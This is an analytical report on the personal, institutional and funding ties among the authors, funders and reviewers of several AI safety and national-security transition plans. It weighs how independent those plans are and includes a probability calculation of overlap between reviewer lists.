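| IAPS | 3 months, extendable | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Up to 45 fellows, spring 2027 |
| Horizon Institute | 1 to 2 years | $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year | 35 fellows, 2026 |
| RAND | Usually 6 months, renewable up to 3 years | $40,000 to $200,000 in the US | – |
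| Kairos (SPAR) | 3 months, part-time | – | Well over 500 mentees expected, 2026 |

### The authors who took this route

According to the AI Futures Project's staff page, Halstead was a fellow at both MATS and IAPS before he joined the project and signed Plan A. The page doesn't give the years. Dean's time at IAPS came before *AI 2027*, so it had ended by April 2025. Severin Field also did both programs, completing MATS before going to IAPS.

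These fellowships connect Plan A to the training system, but they connect it to a rival plan only if one of that plan's signatories also went through them. MATS comes close to linking Plan A with MIRI, since Nate Soares of MIRI mentored Larsen there and MATS features Naci Cankaya of MIRI as an alumnus. But neither Soares nor Cankaya signed the MIRI treaty. A table of plans and fellowships should therefore not give the treaty a 1 under MATS on the basis of a colleague's fellowship.

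On the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project also recommends MATS, the Horizon Fellowship, RAND's fellowship and a course on AI governance to readers who want to get involved. Some of its staff mentor at MATS. Two of the mentors that IAPS featured for 2026, Mauricio Baker of RAND and Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, reviewed *AI 2027* before it came out. Baker supervises work on how countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and Plan A depends on such verification. Future authors who train with these mentors are likely to know the AI Futures Project's arguments before they write their own plans.

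The strength of the tie between two fellows depends on when they attended and whom they worked with. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so most pairs of fellows in the same summer have different mentors. Larsen attended in 2022 and 2023 and may never have overlapped with Halstead. At SPAR, two people could take part in the same round from different continents and never speak. Recording the cohort and mentor as well as the program is therefore useful, though many biographies give neither.

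### Who pays

The AI Futures Project says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and one major individual donor. In September 2025, it reported a $1.44 million grant from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). The fund also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations. About two thirds of the reported money came from donors the project did not name, so outsiders cannot check whether they also support other plans.

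These donors gave money before Plan A was finished, so they could choose authors whose views they liked but could not approve the finished plan. On the same fundraising page, the AI Futures Project said it would probably write an ending to *AI 2027* that it endorsed, with a "playbook" for the US government. But it also told donors that they were betting on the team and its general type of work, and that its activities could change.

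MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists its donors with dates and amounts. In 2025 MATS received about $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and $4.6 million from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed. In March 2026 OpenAI donated access to its products worth an estimated $120,000.

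RAND's fellowship seems to have started with the same money. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, used it to launch a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million a year later, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024). RAND says it has since built on the center that ran the fellowship to create a larger Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and that donors support much of the new center's research.

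Longterm Wiki's page *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The wiki is a secondary source, so anyone compiling a table of funders should first check both figures against the funders' own records.

Open Philanthropy also made grants to MIRI in 2020 and to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety in 2022, so a column for this funder would link the MIRI treaty to *Superintelligence Strategy*. I would not read much into that link, because both grants came more than two years before the plans and the plans recommend very different things.

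 A funder that supports a large part of a small field will connect almost any two organizations in it.

Organizations' funding pages also leave out grants to individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one person for some months. Such a grant may have paid for an author's first work in the field without appearing in any later employer's accounts.

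### Offices and websites

Fellows and researchers also share offices. Those who do the IAPS fellowship in Washington get a desk and a daily lunch, and they describe the relationships they build in the office as one of the most valuable parts of the program. People who eat together hear each other's arguments long before anyone publishes them, and they rarely record these conversations.

Constellation, an AI safety research center, hosts people from several organizations. Lauren Mangla, now managing director of the AI Futures Project, used to decide on membership and events there, and before that ran SPAR. Former MATS staff relaunched Constellation's Astra Fellowship, according to Ryan Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS. Benjamin Chang, a Constellation resident who has worked in the White House and with RAND, also mentors at MATS, according to MATS's *Benjamin Chang, Eli Rose*. Chang co-founded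 a new research organization with Eli Rose, who used to direct AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. None of these people signed any of the six plans, so Constellation connects the institutions around the plans more clearly than it connects the authors.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue, contributed more directly to two of the documents. Three of its staff designed and built the *AI 2027* website. One staff member commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A that they had worked on it for many months, and that colleagues had worked on it for longer. Both documents come from the AI Futures Project, so Lightcone's work on them doesn't link rival plans.

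The same staff member called Plan A a "truly tremendous contribution" and the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, but not the best they had seen. In the discussion that followed, one commenter preferred either a much longer halt or a version that restricts computing power and lets research on algorithms continue more slowly. A member of the AI Futures Project replied to another critic that the halt, Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A". Months of shared work had evidently not settled what to recommend.

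### Teaching a view or choosing people who hold it

If two authors who attended the same program agree, the program may have persuaded them or admitted them because they already agreed. MATS has unusually good evidence that admission plays a part. Its summer 2026 application asked people to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. Mentors put 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth of applicants on their lists, but only 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*.

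The average applicant scored about 69. If each applicant on the mentors' lists scored the average for their fifth, the listed applicants averaged about 77. So the group had moved toward the reference ranking before the program taught anyone. Most of this shift happened in the early screening, before mentors compared applicants.

The effect is modest, though. A randomly chosen applicant from the mentors' lists would outscore a randomly chosen applicant from everyone else about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high score may also reflect wide reading or general ability as much as conviction. The number of AI safety activities on an application barely predicted success, but references from AI safety organizations were the most useful kind of reference, according to MATS. That favors people who already know someone in the field. Larsen applied years earlier, when mentors reviewed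 their own applicants from the start, so these figures don't show how he got in.

There is less evidence about what fellows learn to believe. In 2023 the MATS curriculum included identifying threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. Fellows could easily pick up a view of which dangers matter most from a seminar on threat models. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to change the format of its discussion groups on AI safety strategy, add mentors in governance and rely less on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

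When the 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them, 32 credited better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A change of opinion isn't among the main answers, but people don't always notice where they picked up an opinion. MATS could test whether it changes fellows' opinions by asking them to rank the same risks again at the end, and asking applicants who narrowly missed a place to do the same. If only the fellows moved toward the reference ranking, the program probably taught it to them.

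Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* saw a conflict of interest in Horizon placing staff with the people who write AI laws. Horizon answered that its fellowship doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen fellows for ideology. At that point it had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. This is some evidence that Horizon doesn't select by party, but Republicans and Democrats can hold the same view of how fast AI is advancing.

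Fellows also come from very different careers. Yvette Bourcicot, a 2026 senior fellow, previously led teams setting personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians in the US Army, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Three months at a think tank are unlikely to influence her more than her two decades in national security, but they could matter much more to a student who has never worked anywhere else.

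MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, RAND and the AI Futures Project, organizations whose leaders and staff disagree about how to handle superintelligence. Its alumni's work and recommendations differ just as much. In 2024, MATS reported that two alumni were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that uses the most data. Cankaya went to MIRI, whose proposed treaty would ban large training runs, and Larsen and Halstead recommend slowing down until 2040. The program clearly doesn't commit its fellows to one strategy. It is harder to tell whether they leave with similar forecasts, because the alumni figures cover jobs, papers and funding but not when fellows expect superintelligence to arrive.

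## Where the authors of national-security plans come from

*Superintelligence Strategy* is connected to the other five plans through its first author, Dan Hendrycks, and several people who helped with the paper, all of whom come from AI safety. Otherwise, it seems the most likely of the six to have separate origins. It adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI, and its authors share no laboratory with the other plans' authors. One of them, Eric Schmidt, spent five years leading government bodies that advised on defense and AI.

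### The three authors

Hendrycks earned his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, partly on an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a biography on a Singapore government website. He then founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. In May 2023, CAIS published a statement, signed by more than 500 academics and industry leaders, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. He has also mentored at MATS, the program that trained Larsen and Halstead, according to MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*. That page lists him as an adviser to Scale AI, so it dates from November 2024 or later.

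Hendrycks also became safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, and by November 2024 he was advising Scale AI as well, which labels training data for AI developers and which Alexandr Wang then ran. The roles paid $1 and $12 a year, without equity, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Hendrycks and Scale had already worked together on research for about a year. Because Hendrycks and Wang both signed the plan, their tie doesn't link it to a rival plan, but it is a reason not to treat the three signatures as three separate opinions.

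Wang left Scale in June 2025, three months after the paper came out. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts* that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired him for a team developing superintelligence. Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that he was Meta's chief AI officer by October 2026. Wang was selling data to frontier AI companies when he signed the plan, and he now leads Meta's effort to build frontier AI. An affiliation table should list him under Scale AI, because a job he took later can't have influenced the text.

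Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and stayed on as executive chairman and then technical adviser. He led the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) from 2018 to 2021. These dates come from *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a biography for an April 2025 congressional hearing. The biography mentions no AI safety organization.

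### The people they thank

Hendrycks and two co-authors thank 20 people at the end of their paper. Five of those people worked on it directly, bringing the number of contributors to at least eight. Adam Khoja was closely involved in creating the paper, Suryansh Mehta helped with the analysis and drafting, and Corin Katzke, Daniel King and Laura Hiscott contributed to the draft.

The acknowledgments don't state a role for the other 15 people. Several of the best known work on AI safety rather than defense, including Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; Andrew Critch, a researcher; and Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos. Another, Iskander Rehman, is a scholar of military strategy.

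Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is also among the 15. He therefore helped fund the group behind Plan A and had some part, probably as a reader, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Neither link gave him control over a text, but a table that lists only employers would omit both.

### A commission and its successor

Congress created the NSCAI in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Its 15 commissioners included Andy Jassy, then of Amazon Web Services, and Jason Matheny, then at Georgetown University, according to the NSCAI's list. Congressional committee leaders and cabinet secretaries nominated most of them. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Schmidt.

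When the commission closed in October 2021, the team behind its 756-page report carried on with Schmidt's backing, as Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive of the new organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Thornberry and Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, joined the board, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Tara Rigler ran communications at both organizations, according to that announcement and NSCAI's *Staff List*. Bajraktari later told senators that SCSP was carrying forward the commission's mission and work.

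The commission and SCSP therefore share an origin, much as *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* do. An official who cited both the commission and SCSP in support of a policy would be relying largely on one group of people.

Some of the ideas in Aschenbrenner's plan also appeared earlier in this lineage. In May 2024, a month before *Situational Awareness* came out, SCSP published a blueprint for American technology strategy. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the two and concludes that fairly mainstream policy discussions in Washington were already moving in a similar direction. If that is right, officials who found Aschenbrenner persuasive in the summer of 2024 may have already heard much of the case for American leadership from people who had never worked at OpenAI. The overlap would then be one of the better examples of agreement between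 separate sources. But both documents could have been reacting to the same news, and the post is one reader's impression.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts, on deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. The last is the closest to SCSP's stated purpose, which is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. The paper doesn't list who contributed what, and Hendrycks could have written all of it, so this similarity doesn't show that Schmidt contributed the competitiveness part and Hendrycks the worry about losing control.

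### RAND, CSET and CNAS

Three think tanks do much of the research on AI and national security: RAND, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). None of them signed any of the six plans, but officials read their reports alongside the plans, and *Superintelligence Strategy* cites at least four reports from RAND and two from CNAS.

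Jason Matheny links CSET and RAND, having led both. He directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American spy agencies, before becoming CSET's founding director. He then led White House policy on technology and national security, and has run RAND since July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, gives his main White House title as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. He also served as a commissioner under Schmidt.

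Matheny's earlier employers include Oxford University, but the biography doesn't name a department. That isn't enough to list him under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two institutes left blank for Google DeepMind's plan. CNAS also has a biography of him, *Dr. Jason Matheny*, which lists his posts elsewhere but no role at CNAS. Think tanks publish such pages for guest speakers, so this one doesn't justify a 1 for CNAS in an affiliation table either.

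Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, gave Georgetown $55 million in 2019 to start CSET. Matheny, who led the center at first, came from the intelligence agencies. Helen Toner, its first director of strategy, reached national-security policy through her earlier work at Open Philanthropy. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023 and became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

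CNAS has closer ties to Schmidt's circle. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, co-founded it in 2007 and joined SCSP's board when SCSP started. Robert Work ran CNAS before he became deputy secretary of defense. Open Philanthropy has also made grants to CNAS and paid to start RAND's technology fellowship, so one funder would connect all three think tanks to MIRI and CAIS. According to Mitre, RAND discloses who paid for each study it publishes, and a table of those disclosures would be more informative than one that treats RAND as a single recipient.

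#### RAND's five problems

In early 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on the problems AGI poses for national security. Mitre (2025) summarized it for a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the paper, and their list of threats is close to RAND's.

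| RAND's problem | Closest threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Response that Hendrycks and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Destabilizing superweapons | Deterrence |
| Systemic shifts in power | Shifting basis of power | Competitiveness |
| Nonexperts able to build weapons of mass destruction | Terrorism | Nonproliferation |
| Artificial entities with agency | Unleashed AI agents; erosion of control; losing control of AI that improves itself | All three |
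| Instability | No separate entry | Deterrence is meant to prevent it |

Because one document cites the other, they can't count as two independent lists. The overlap doesn't prove borrowing, though, since anyone listing security threats from AI might arrive at these headings.

RAND looks more independent on timing. Mitre, Predd and two colleagues presented AGI as plausible and its pace as deeply uncertain, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", whereas Aschenbrenner named 2027. RAND's staff would probably have given a date too if they had simply absorbed the AI companies' forecasts.

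In September 2025 RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Two other contributors, James Fearon and Jane Vaynman, study war and arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues had cited both six months earlier, and they also cited *On Thermonuclear War*, which Herman Kahn published in 1960 while working at RAND. So deterrence plans share a literature that is older than AI safety. If its lessons about nuclear weapons don't apply to AI, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake, even if they have never met.

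### Moves between government and the companies

People in this area often move between government and AI companies. Michael Kratsios was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and then a managing director at Scale AI. In 2025 he returned to government as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Musk, who founded xAI, led the Department of Government Efficiency for the first months of 2025 and then went back to his companies. Hendrycks advised Scale while Kratsios worked there and had advised Musk since 2023. These links gave the plan's authors a route to officials, but they don't show that any official influenced the plan.

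Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), has since hired from both AI companies and government. In June 2026 it named Devin Kim as president. Kim came from xAI and had earlier worked at Scale AI, and Hendrycks advised both companies. CAIS also opened the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Isaac Harris, who heads the institute, spent 23 years in the Navy and advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security. The institute's chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting secretary of commerce, and its research director came from RAND.

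All of these people arrived at least a year after *Superintelligence Strategy* was published, which suggests that Hendrycks wrote about national security first and recruited national-security staff afterward. In a table without dates, a reader would see CAIS's strong ties to defense and trade policy and could easily conclude that the plan grew out of them.

| Main route | Person | Posts | Plan signed |
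|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, intelligence or trade | Abeyta | Nuclear security, State Department, White House; MIRI | MIRI treaty |
| Defense, intelligence or trade | Matheny | Intelligence research; CSET; White House; RAND from July 2022 | None |
| Defense, intelligence or trade | Bajraktari | White House; NSCAI from 2018; SCSP from 2021 | None |
| Defense, intelligence or trade | Harris and Pelter | Navy and Pentagon; Commerce Department; CAIS's institute from June 2026 | None |
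| AI safety | Hendrycks | Open Philanthropy fellowship; CAIS | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| AI safety | Toner | Open Philanthropy; CSET from 2019 | None |
| Technology company | Schmidt | Google from 2001; defense and AI commissions, 2016 to 2021 | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| Technology company | Wang | Scale AI until June 2025; then Meta | *Superintelligence Strategy* |

A plan's subject is a poor guide to where its authors come from. Of the six plans, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Situational Awareness* are the two that use the vocabulary of national security, but none of their four authors made a career in government. Schmidt led two advisory bodies, but only after running Google, and Aschenbrenner came from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Brian Abeyta, who has the longest documented national-security career of any signatory, signed the MIRI treaty.

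### How the plan answers its rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues had clearly read the people they disagree with. On each issue, they set out three levels of control over AI and recommend the middle one. For managing risk, the low option is to accelerate without restrictions and the high option is to pause AI. For the balance of power between states, the high option is a strategic monopoly won through an "AI Manhattan Project", which is close to what Aschenbrenner expected the US government to attempt.

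They argue that a US bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would be more likely to provoke an attack than to win lasting superiority. If a US crash program succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the United States lost control of the system, China could suffer along with everyone else. Either way, China would have a reason to sabotage the program before it finished, and large data centers are hard to hide or defend.

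The same reasoning counts against a "pivotal act", a proposal long associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The idea is that whoever first has a sufficiently powerful AI uses it to do something drastic that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. The motive is to save the world, not to rule it, but rivals such as China could not tell whether the group with the AI planned to act once and then stop or to dominate.

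Deterrence depends on whether sabotage works. Hendrycks also presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, with extra commentary for its readers. One reader replied that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, that there are dozens of major data center campuses, and that AI would soon improve defenses as well. This is a serious objection to deterrence by hacking, but it has less force against physical strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues also expect. However, a state would need to be much more frightened to bomb a data center than to hack one.

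The plan's long-term goal is less distinctive than its means. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow a slow, internationally supervised effort to build superintelligence once relations between the great powers improve, with countries negotiating how to share the benefits. Plan A, published 16 months later, also has countries advancing slowly together. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a 2024 MIRI report on verifying AI agreements, which Aaron Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart before he worked on the treaty.

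Hendrycks has since moved closer to MIRI. On a panel in November 2026, he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the protein-folding model AlphaFold, according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. He said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now needed. The moderator said Hendrycks had been advising several AI companies until hours earlier. His proposal would still let companies sell access to existing models, and he didn't call for the research ban that MIRI wants. But he now favors a version of the option that his own paper classed as too much control.

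Two months before the panel, Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. He therefore does not speak for everyone in AI safety. His work in the field still shows where he learned about the risks, just as Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI shows where Kokotajlo learned about them.

### Joined by a few people

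*Superintelligence Strategy* can reasonably be counted as a partly separate source. Hendrycks connects it to the AI safety field through his fellowship, his nonprofit and MATS, and Tallinn connects it to the AI Futures Project. Without those two, the only documented ties to the other five plans would be Google, which Schmidt had stopped running 14 years before Google DeepMind's plan came out, and some of the other people thanked at the end of the paper. If Schmidt and Wang had written it by themselves, there would be a good case for counting it as a separate lineage.

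The plan's joint authorship makes it a more independent source on some questions than on others. Schmidt's years on defense boards give him grounds outside AI safety for a view on whether China would sabotage an American project. The plan adds less to the other plans on whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system, because Hendrycks had argued for years that this could happen, among the same people who read and fund those plans.

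## Co-authors, reviewers and acknowledgments

Authors usually show drafts of a plan to people whose judgment they trust before publishing it, and they often thank those people by name. These acknowledgments record ties that don't appear in job histories, since a reviewer can catch errors, suggest ideas or absorb the authors' assumptions without ever having worked with them. But authors choose whom to thank and how to describe the help, so acknowledgments are less uniform than employment records.

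### The readers of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project says on its *AI 2027* website that hundreds of people reviewed the text. It names 79 who agreed to be listed there, but doesn't give their employers. Here are 19 of them, grouped by where they worked when the scenario came out in April 2025.

| Employer in April 2025 | Reviewers of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| MIRI | Malo Bourgon, Joseph Rogero |
| Anthropic | Holden Karnofsky |
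| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit | Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris |
| Forethought | Rose Hadshar, William MacAskill |
| CSET | Helen Toner |
| Open Philanthropy | Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra |
| RAND | Mauricio Baker |
| IAPS | Oscar Delaney |
| Had left OpenAI in late 2024 | Steven Adler, Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell, Richard Ngo |
| Universities | Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus (emeritus) |

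Looking reviewers up doesn't always show who they are or where they worked at the time. Matt Chessen, another reviewer, co-wrote a RAND paper in March 2026, but that doesn't show where he worked eleven months earlier. The list also includes a Sam Bowman, a name shared by a safety researcher at Anthropic and an editor of the magazine *Works in Progress*, and the name alone doesn't show which of them read the draft.

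Nanda matters most for the question of independence because he co-wrote Google DeepMind's plan. The two plans share no laboratory, so he is their clearest direct link. The link is weak, since he was one of thirty authors on that plan and one of hundreds of readers of the other. Both plans also came out in the same month, which left little time for either to influence the other through him.

The 79 names can't be read as a list of supporters, because they include Marcus, a longtime critic of the idea that scaling up language models will lead to human-level AI. The AI Futures Project took comments from him. Aschenbrenner, who wrote another of the plans, uses him as an example of a skeptic whose forecasts were wrong, noting in a footnote that GPT-3 overcame the limits Marcus had seen in GPT-2.

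Some of the 79 people who commented also worked on forecasts. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Tolga Bilge was one of four forecasters from the company FutureSearch, which the AI Futures Project credits with "independent forecasting" for the project's research on timelines, the speed of AI progress and company revenue. The forecasters may well have reached their numbers on their own, but Bilge also reviewed the scenario, so FutureSearch has a link to it beyond the forecasts.

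The named reviewers were only part of *AI 2027*'s audience before publication. The AI Futures Project tested its ideas in more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and has now run more than 30. Each four-hour exercise suits 8 to 14 players, so 30 would have had between 240 and 420 places. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

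Every exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The exercises end in many different ways, including a few world wars, so players don't learn to expect any one outcome. But a player who later writes a plan has spent an afternoon reasoning from the AI Futures Project's premises, and probably won't think to mention it in the acknowledgments.

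### Two contributors who wrote the next plan

The AI Futures Project thanks David Abecassis and Lisa Thiergart, who founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team, for early ideas and feedback on *AI 2027*. Abecassis also wrote an alternate branch of the story. Seven months after *AI 2027* came out, he and three co-authors published a rival plan, the MIRI treaty, and thanked Kokotajlo and Larsen for their comments.

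The two groups therefore helped each other, sometimes early enough to affect the ideas as well as the wording. If *AI 2027* and the treaty agree on some point about how a race would unfold, Abecassis could be the reason, and an outsider can't tell which group thought of it first. But his influence had limits, because the treaty recommends a halt that the AI Futures Project has considered and decided against.

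Ryan Greenblatt reviewed *AI 2027* and then joined its authors. He signed Plan A 15 months later, but he isn't listed among the staff on the AI Futures Project's website. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research and came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. When the plan came out, Greenblatt wrote that it wasn't likely to happen, but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile. He also thought a partial or badly executed version would still help.

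In April 2025 Greenblatt's comments were an outside check on the AI Futures Project, but by July 2026 he was recommending a plan he had helped write. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood, called Plan A the best summary of the range of possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. Shlegeris had also reviewed *AI 2027*, so he already knew the project well.

Much of Plan A's early reception also came from people who had worked on it or on *AI 2027*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, introduces the plan with first reactions from 15 people. Four of them had helped write it, one had reviewed it and two others had reviewed *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz is also on the *AI 2027* reviewer list. The other eight people he quotes have no role in either document recorded in the lists or the post. One of them, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, liked the plan's push for transparency but didn't agree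 with everything in it.

### Comparing the lists

At the start of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thanks nine people by name, "and many others", for formative discussions: Avital Balwit, James Bradbury, Collin Burns, Sholto Douglas, Holden Karnofsky, Jan Leike, Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman and Ilya Sutskever. He also thanks "many friends" for feedback on drafts, without naming any. *AI 2027* names its draft readers but leaves out most of the earlier conversations.

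Shulman and Karnofsky appear on both lists. They may have influenced the two plans differently, because formative discussions happen before an author has settled on an argument and reviews happen after. Karnofsky was at the Carnegie Endowment when Aschenbrenner thanked him and at Anthropic when *AI 2027* came out.

Some of the nine people Aschenbrenner thanks also have ties to the writers of two other plans. Balwit and Leike, who helped him form his views, were working for Amodei at Anthropic by June 2024. Burns had built MMLU, a widely used test of AI models' knowledge, with Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Aschenbrenner credits both men with the test but thanks only Burns.

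Ideas can also pass between authors in public. Aschenbrenner opens his first chapter with Sutskever's remark that the models "just want to learn", which he took from an interview where Amodei relayed it to Patel. He thanks Sutskever and Patel but not Amodei.

Scher and colleagues thank ten readers of the MIRI treaty, five of whom had written or reviewed *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Larsen were co-authors, and Bourgon, Rogero and Delaney were reviewers. Bourgon and Rogero work at MIRI, however, and would probably have read their colleagues' treaty anyway. Of the three reviewers, only Delaney, of IAPS, read both documents as an outsider.

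*Superintelligence Strategy* shares one name with the *AI 2027* list, Aidan O'Gara. Hendrycks and colleagues thank Joshua Clymer, whose link to *AI 2027* is less obvious. The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, and one of its three examples of work that would qualify is Clymer's story about an AI takeover. Another is by Samuel Hammond, who reviewed *AI 2027*.

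A seventh document, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, is useful for comparison. Scher and colleagues cite it among the proposals to prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it. Its separate *Acknowledgements* page lists ten people who commented on the manuscript, including Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn.

| Two lists | Sizes | Names on both |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* | 79 and 9 | Karnofsky, Shulman |
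| *AI 2027* and the MIRI treaty | 79 and 10 | Bourgon, Delaney, Rogero |
| *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy* | 79 and 20 | O'Gara |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Keep the Future Human* | 20 and 10 | Tallinn, Tegmark |
| The six other pairs | – | None |

*AI 2027* is in three of the four pairs that share a name. The lists for *Situational Awareness*, the MIRI treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* have nobody in common. The AI Futures Project may therefore be the center of the field, but its list is also by far the longest, and long lists of readers or authors produce more links by chance.

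### How surprising is an overlap of two?

Two shared names out of nine sounds like a lot. Whether it is depends on how many people either author might have thanked.

Suppose that Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project had each picked names at random from the same pool of 1,000 people who could usefully comment on such a plan. Each of Aschenbrenner's nine names would then have a 7.9% chance of being on the *AI 2027* list, and the expected overlap would be 0.71 names. The chance of no shared names is about 48%, of exactly one about 37%, and of two or more about 15%.

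With a pool of N people, the chance of exactly k shared names is C(79, k) · C(N − 79, 9 − k) / C(N, 9), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. This chance depends very heavily on N.

| People in the pool | Expected overlap | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.42 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 1,900 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

The overlap would be strong evidence that the two authors drew on the same circle if the pool were 10,000 people, but unremarkable if it were 500. Chance would produce the overlap less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance, only if the pool were larger than about 1,900, and nobody knows its size nearly that precisely. Aschenbrenner's own estimate points to a small pool. He writes that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understand what is coming.

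But a small pool doesn't make the authors independent. If only 500 people can usefully comment on a transition plan, it's unsurprising that every author consults some of the same ones, but those people still commented on more than one plan. The calculation can show whether two authors share more readers than a random draw would give them, but not how much the shared readers influenced either plan.

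Random picking is also unrealistic, because authors ask well-known people more often. If half of the names on each list come from the same 200 prominent people in a pool of 10,000, the chance of two or more shared names rises from 0.002 to about 0.23. Shulman and Karnofsky had both written about the risks of advanced AI for many years by 2024, so almost any author would think to ask them.

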